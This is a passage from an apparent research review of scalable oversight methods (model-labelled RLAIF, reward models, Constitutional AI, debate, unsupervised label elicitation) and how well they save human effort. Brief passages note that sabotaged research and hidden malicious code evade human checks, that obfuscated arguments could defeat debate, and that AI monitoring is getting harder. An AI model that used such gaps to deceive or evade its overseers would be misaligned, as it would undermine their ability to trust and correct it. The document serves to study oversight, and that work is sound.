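The evidence that checking works is much stronger for accidental mistakes than for deliberate ones. Automated checkers now find nearly all the known errors in policy papers. But people do badly at spotting sabotaged research, and debate hasn't clearly helped. In Engels and colleagues' game with malicious code, greater ability favoured the hiding side. A developer who is mainly worried about accidental mistakes can therefore rely on Leike's argument much more than one who suspects the policy is deceptive.

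#### Using independent supervisors

A developer can also combine supervisors that are likely to make different mistakes. Using models from several companies may help less than their number suggests, given the correlation estimate. Combining different kinds of evidence should help more, such as test results and a model's review of the code. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* suggests deploying a system only if unaided people and people with AI help both conclude it is safe. This would protect against an assistant that misleads people about something they could have judged correctly alone. It can't catch a flaw both groups miss, and it will reject more safe systems.

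Developers already commonly use one leading model to monitor another, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The institute's tests indicate that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

#### Yudkowsky and Irving

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, debated scalable oversight with Geoffrey Irving for 90 minutes in August 2026. Irving is one of the originators of AI debate and now chief scientist at the organisation Resolution. The LessWrong user gustaf (2026) wrote up the discussion in *Transcript*. Yudkowsky expected "superalignment", the alignment of AI systems far more capable than people, to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed.

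Irving had earlier helped to set out a more hopeful case in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that debate could solve outer alignment, the problem of giving a model a training objective that matches what people want, but only with good human input, guarantees about how thoroughly the model explores during training, and a solution to obfuscated arguments, which are too complicated for an honest debater to pinpoint the flaw.

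Researchers don't yet know how serious that last problem is in practice. In an online comment, Irving wrote that experiments since the original debate paper were too underpowered to detect it, and that he hoped for more tests with human participants and more datasets designed to expose it. The good results for debate are therefore weak evidence that it would withstand a model that had learned to argue this way.

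Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view from an interview that November. Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

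## Models trained on human labels against models trained on model labels

The most direct test of a model grader is to train one policy on people's labels and another on the grader's, then have people compare the results. Experiments by Egashira and colleagues showed that measuring the grader's accuracy isn't enough.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Both policies should start from the same model, and both sets of labels should cover the same outputs. Researchers also have to decide what to equalise, because a person's label costs so much more than a model's:

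- With the same number of labels, the experiment shows whether a policy learns as much from a model's label as from a person's.
- With the same total cost, it shows which labels a developer should buy.
- With the same human hours, including those spent building and checking the grader, it tests the efficiency argument.

The choice of grader can also bias the comparison, because a model will tend to give higher scores to a policy trained on that model's labels. People should therefore judge the finished policies, using the same instructions as the people who labelled the training data.

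### Summaries and chatbot answers

Lee and colleagues held the number of labels fixed. They took existing sets of human comparisons and had the largest PaLM 2 model label the same pairs. Then they trained a reward model on each set of labels and used each reward model to train a small policy. People judged the policies.

| | Starting model | Human labels | Model labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model's | | 73% | 71% |
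| Helpful answers: preferred to the starting model's | | 64% | 63% |
| Answers rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, people preferred the policy trained on model labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpfulness. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split, but its advantage in harmlessness was statistically significant. Correcting for length changed the preference rates to 47% for summaries and 50% for helpfulness, and slightly widened the gap in harmlessness.

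The reward models trained on human labels were better at predicting new human choices on all three tasks. For helpfulness, they were right 76.0% of the time, compared with 67.8% for those trained on model labels, yet the two policies were about equally good. Part of the difference in accuracy is probably because the test choices came from the same source as the human training labels. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained two policies on model labels from different prompts. People preferred the summaries from the policy with the less accurate reward model 59% of the time. A developer therefore can't rank two sources of labels just by comparing the accuracy of their reward models.

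Training a reward model on both human and model labels didn't help. People preferred the resulting policy's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 74% when the reward model was trained on human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues suggest training on model labels first, then collecting human labels on the improved policy's outputs. Mallen and Belrose's successful mixtures also used the cheap labels first. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) proposes using a small amount of human data to correct the bias in a large set of model labels.

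Lee and colleagues estimated that a model label costs about a tenth as much as a human one. They assumed that an annotator reads about 300 words for each label, at 11 cents per 50 words, and that GPT-4 compares each pair twice. At these prices, labelling the 92,000 comparisons in the summary data costs about $62,000 with people and $5,500 with a model. An experiment with equal budgets could therefore have used about a million model labels. That might have favoured the model, although Banerjee and colleagues found that extra model-generated data soon stopped helping.

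The estimate omits the cost of training annotators. Lee and colleagues' method saves most of the human labels but not all, because they chose the model's prompt for each task by checking its answers against 3,000 to 4,000 human comparisons.

### A change of instructions in Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues found that models trained on harmlessness labels from a model were less harmful than equally helpful models trained on harmlessness labels from humans. To compare them, they had crowdworkers talk to two models at once and choose the better reply at each turn. They collected 10,274 comparisons of helpfulness and 8,135 of harmlessness across 24 versions of their models, and converted the choices into chess-style ratings.

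The comparison wasn't entirely fair to the policy trained on human labels, because those labels often favoured evasive replies. For the final evaluation, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer a reply that explained its objections over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The policy therefore lost points for behaviour that its training had rewarded. Its harmlessness rating fell late in training, and Bai and colleagues suspect that this was because it was becoming more evasive.

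The evaluation also used workers from a different company, and only the policies trained on model labels had first learned from revised answers. The result is good evidence that a developer can change a policy's behaviour by rewriting a few principles, but weaker evidence that a model applies the same instructions better than people do. To test that, people would have to relabel the old comparisons under the new instructions.

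### When a stronger labeller looks like a better method

A policy can also improve because the labels come from a stronger model than its earlier training data did. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) examined a recipe then common for open models. A model first learned to imitate answers written by GPT-3.5, then trained on GPT-4's choices between pairs of answers. The second stage usually brought a large improvement, but it was also the first stage to use GPT-4, so the improvement did not establish that RLAIF worked better than imitation.

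To separate the two effects, Sharma and colleagues trained the same open models to imitate GPT-4's answers to the same questions, without any comparisons. These models did as well as the RLAIF models or better in every case. When both the answers and the comparisons came from GPT-4, the comparisons added little or nothing. The results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4.

The same model supplied the comparisons and judged the finished policies. This should have favoured RLAIF, so the success of plain imitation is more convincing. It also means that the study measured which responses GPT-4 or Claude rated higher, without checking whether people agreed.

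Sharma and colleagues offer an explanation based on which answers the policy is trained on. Suppose that a weak policy's answers typically rank around the 40th percentile of all possible answers and a strong model's around the 80th. If the strong model only chooses between two of the weak policy's answers, the policy rarely trains on a very good one. If the policy imitates the strong model, it trains on good answers from the start. In a simulation with these numbers, imitation worked better. Comparisons could still make the policy better than the strong model if some of the policy's answers were already better than the strong model's.

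The results also depended on the pretrained model. Llama 7B gained little from comparisons, even when the better Mistral 7B wrote the answers. Mistral 7B did nearly as well with Llama's answers as with its own. An experiment on a single pretrained model may therefore give a misleading impression of either kind of label.

Sharma and colleagues caution against applying their result to human feedback. People often recognise a better answer than they would take the trouble to write. Unlike a person, a model may also need more compute to choose between two answers than to write one, because it has to read both first. A developer who replaces people with a model therefore shouldn't assume that comparisons are still the best feedback to collect.

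The labeller in Lee and colleagues' main experiment was also much larger than the policy. When they used a labeller the same size as the policy, people preferred the trained policy's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time, against 71% with the large labeller. The difference was not statistically significant, so a stronger labeller doesn't explain most of the improvement. But the small labeller matched people's preferences on only 62.7% of comparisons, 15 points below the large one. Lee and colleagues also did not directly compare the policy trained on the small labeller's labels with one trained on human labels.

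This matters most to the companies with the strongest models, because they have no stronger model to provide labels. The experiments relevant to them are those in which the labeller is no stronger than the model being trained.

### Labels with few people or none

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used neither human labels nor a stronger model. Their method has a pretrained model label a set of examples so that the labels fit together. Take four claims:

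- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests.

The labels false, true, false, true all follow from one idea of harmlessness, so a model that sees three of them can easily predict the fourth. The method looks for the labels with the highest value of

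$$U=\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{all the other labelled examples})-I,$$

where $y_i$ is the label of example $x_i$, $I$ counts contradictions, such as calling each of two answers better than the other, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Without the second term, the model could make every label predictable by marking everything true.

The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, the model labels a new example or revises an old one, then fixes any contradictions this causes. The algorithm keeps every change that raises $U$ and occasionally one that lowers it, which helps it escape from a poor set of labels.

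Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on these labels and on labels from other sources. The table gives the trained models' accuracy on new examples.

| Task | Comparison labels | GPT-4o's labels | Labels made without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematical solution correct? | 78.1%, reference labels | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 92.0%, reference labels | 81.9% | 90.9% |
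| Which chatbot answer is better? | 65.5%, crowdworkers' labels | 65.2% | 68.0% |

The new labels nearly matched the reference labels and did slightly better than the crowdworkers'. But each crowdworker label came from one person, while the test used the majority verdict of four. Training on majority verdicts might have closed the gap, but it would have taken four times the human effort.

In the largest experiment, Wen and colleagues trained a chatbot. The pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 comparisons by which answer was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model on these labels, then trained a policy on its scores for 250,000 rollouts. They trained a second policy with a reward model that had learned from the human labels Anthropic uses in production. The two policies did equally well on average. The policy trained without human labels was better on chat and safety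 but worse on mathematics and code, where Wen and colleagues suspect the human labels were of higher quality.

A reward model from Anthropic's production system judged both policies, so this experiment doesn't show which one people would prefer. It does show that most of the human time is saved by training a reward model instead of labelling every rollout by hand. At 25 labels an hour, 250,000 rollouts would take 10,000 hours, while the 5,000 comparisons used to train a reward model would take 200. That saves 98% of the time, and replacing the human labels with model labels saves the other 2%. Replacing them matters more if each comparison needs an expensive expert.

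Wen and colleagues also found that their labels were more useful than equally accurate labels made by adding random mistakes to correct ones. This does not necessarily conflict with the earlier argument that consistent mistakes do more harm than random ones. In this test, a model read the labels as examples before classifying new cases. No policy trained against the labels, so none could learn to exploit their mistakes.

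The method can't discover a preference that the pretrained model doesn't already associate with the task. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. People still have to state any unusual preference. Wen and colleagues suggest writing principles, as in Constitutional AI, and checking whether the model interprets them as intended.

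A small set of human labels can also convey such preferences. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations, then used it to label a larger set of chatbot comparisons. In a small human evaluation, the policy trained on these labels beat one trained on all 50,000 original human labels 76.2% of the time. As with the selective relabelling by Xu and colleagues, the classifier may have removed some noise from the original labels.

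### Writing, medicine and other expert work

Saving human effort would be most valuable on open-ended tasks that need expert raters, but there is less evidence about these tasks. Most recent studies compare graders or rubrics without training matching policies, one on expert labels and one on model labels. Ye and Benton's experiment on stories and research plans came close to this comparison, but it used a model as the expert.

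Human preferences still seem useful for training models to judge fiction. *LitBench* (2025) trained reward models on preferences from Reddit, and the best one matched people's choices in 78% of comparisons, more than model judges without this training did. But readers disagreed with its rankings of new model-written stories 40% of the time.

*Writer-R1* (2026) compared written criteria as feedback for models revising their own texts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's revisions scored 0.838 with criteria curated by people and 0.864 with criteria from a small model trained to write them. For LongCat-Flash-Chat, the human criteria worked best. A model critic gave these scores, so the small advantage of the model-written criteria with DeepSeek may not reflect human readers' preferences.

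In medicine, *RubricRAG* (2026) found that model-written rubrics lacked much of the clinical detail in human-written ones. But Gunjal and colleagues got slightly better results from training on model-written rubrics. Both findings could be right if a small policy mostly makes mistakes that a general rubric can catch. In that case, experts' detailed criteria would become more useful as the policy improves.

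A generated rubric can also differ from an expert's without being worse. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) scored the same eight answers to each financial question with generated rubrics and with expert ones. On one of its three test sets, the expert rubrics listed many facts that the question hadn't asked for, so rubrics that listed more facts agreed with them better.

Experts may achieve more by describing a task well than by labelling outputs. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent design valid tests that current research agents would find hard, and models checked the quality of each test. Claude Opus 5, which had no part in designing the tests, scored 98.0 out of 100 on one designed without human direction. It also took two versions of a test of whether authors had answered their reviewers' criticisms. It scored 83.1 on the version designed from a person's one-sentence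 description of the goal, and 65.9 on the version designed from a person's detailed instructions and selection of sources.

A second test showed a smaller difference, with scores of 90.7 and 84.4. Each test had only ten tasks. The agent that worked without direction chose its own subject, so the 98.0 isn't directly comparable. Li and colleagues expect the need for human direction to change as models improve.

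### Which schemes AI companies use

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) reports no documented case of leading AI companies using scalable oversight protocols in production. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Meta have all trained models with feedback from other models. The 2025 survey *Large Language Models Post-training* covered RLAIF alongside RLHF as a main method of alignment.

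The two statements are about different schemes. The October paper cites the study by Kenton and colleagues as its example of progress, so its statement appears to be about protocols such as debate. The schemes in wide use are reward models, written principles and rubrics.

Some of the confusion comes from the term "scalable oversight". Under the older definition by Amodei and colleagues, reward models and RLAIF also count, and companies have used them in production for years. OpenAI's code reviewer is a critic in everyday use, but its published results cover code review, not the collection of training labels. Some companies may also use debate without disclosing it.

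Model graders are probably more common than debate because a developer can replace the source of the labels and leave the rest of RLHF unchanged. Debate needs several model outputs for each label, and its benefits have been less consistent.

### The schemes side by side

Few of the studies measured human hours, so most of the savings below are in labels or expert samples.

| Scheme | Comparison made | Result | Human effort saved | Main weakness |
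|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Christiano and colleagues: true reward on robot tasks | Nearly equal | Over 99% of judgements | Policies exploit its mistakes |
| Written feedback for a grader | Ye and Benton: direct training on expert scores | Equal with enough feedback | 3 to 10 times fewer expert samples | A model played the expert |
| Comparisons labelled by a model | Lee and colleagues: human labels on the same pairs | Equal, or better on harmlessness | Most labels | Labeller much larger than the policy |
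| Written principles | Bai and colleagues: human harmlessness labels | Less harmful | All harmlessness labels | Instructions to raters had changed |
| Labels that fit together | Wen and colleagues: production human labels | Equal on average | All labels | Misses unusual preferences |
| Model-written rubrics | Gunjal and colleagues: human-written rubrics | About equal | Writing a rubric per question | Same model graded training and tests |
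| Critics | Saunders and colleagues, McAleese and colleagues: unaided people | More flaws found; labels not clearly better | Unknown for training labels | No policy trained on the labels |
| Routing | Jain and colleagues: people or the model alone | More accurate than either | 85% of cases | Misses confident mistakes |
| Relabelling selected pairs | Xu and colleagues: human labels on every pair | Better | Over 90% of labels | Unusually consistent "human" labels |
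| Splitting up the task | Wu and colleagues: human-written book summaries | Much worse on average | Over 50 times less time per judgement | Errors build up |
| Debate | Khan and colleagues, Elasky and colleagues: hearing one side | Better in most tests | Less to read | Judge must check the objections |
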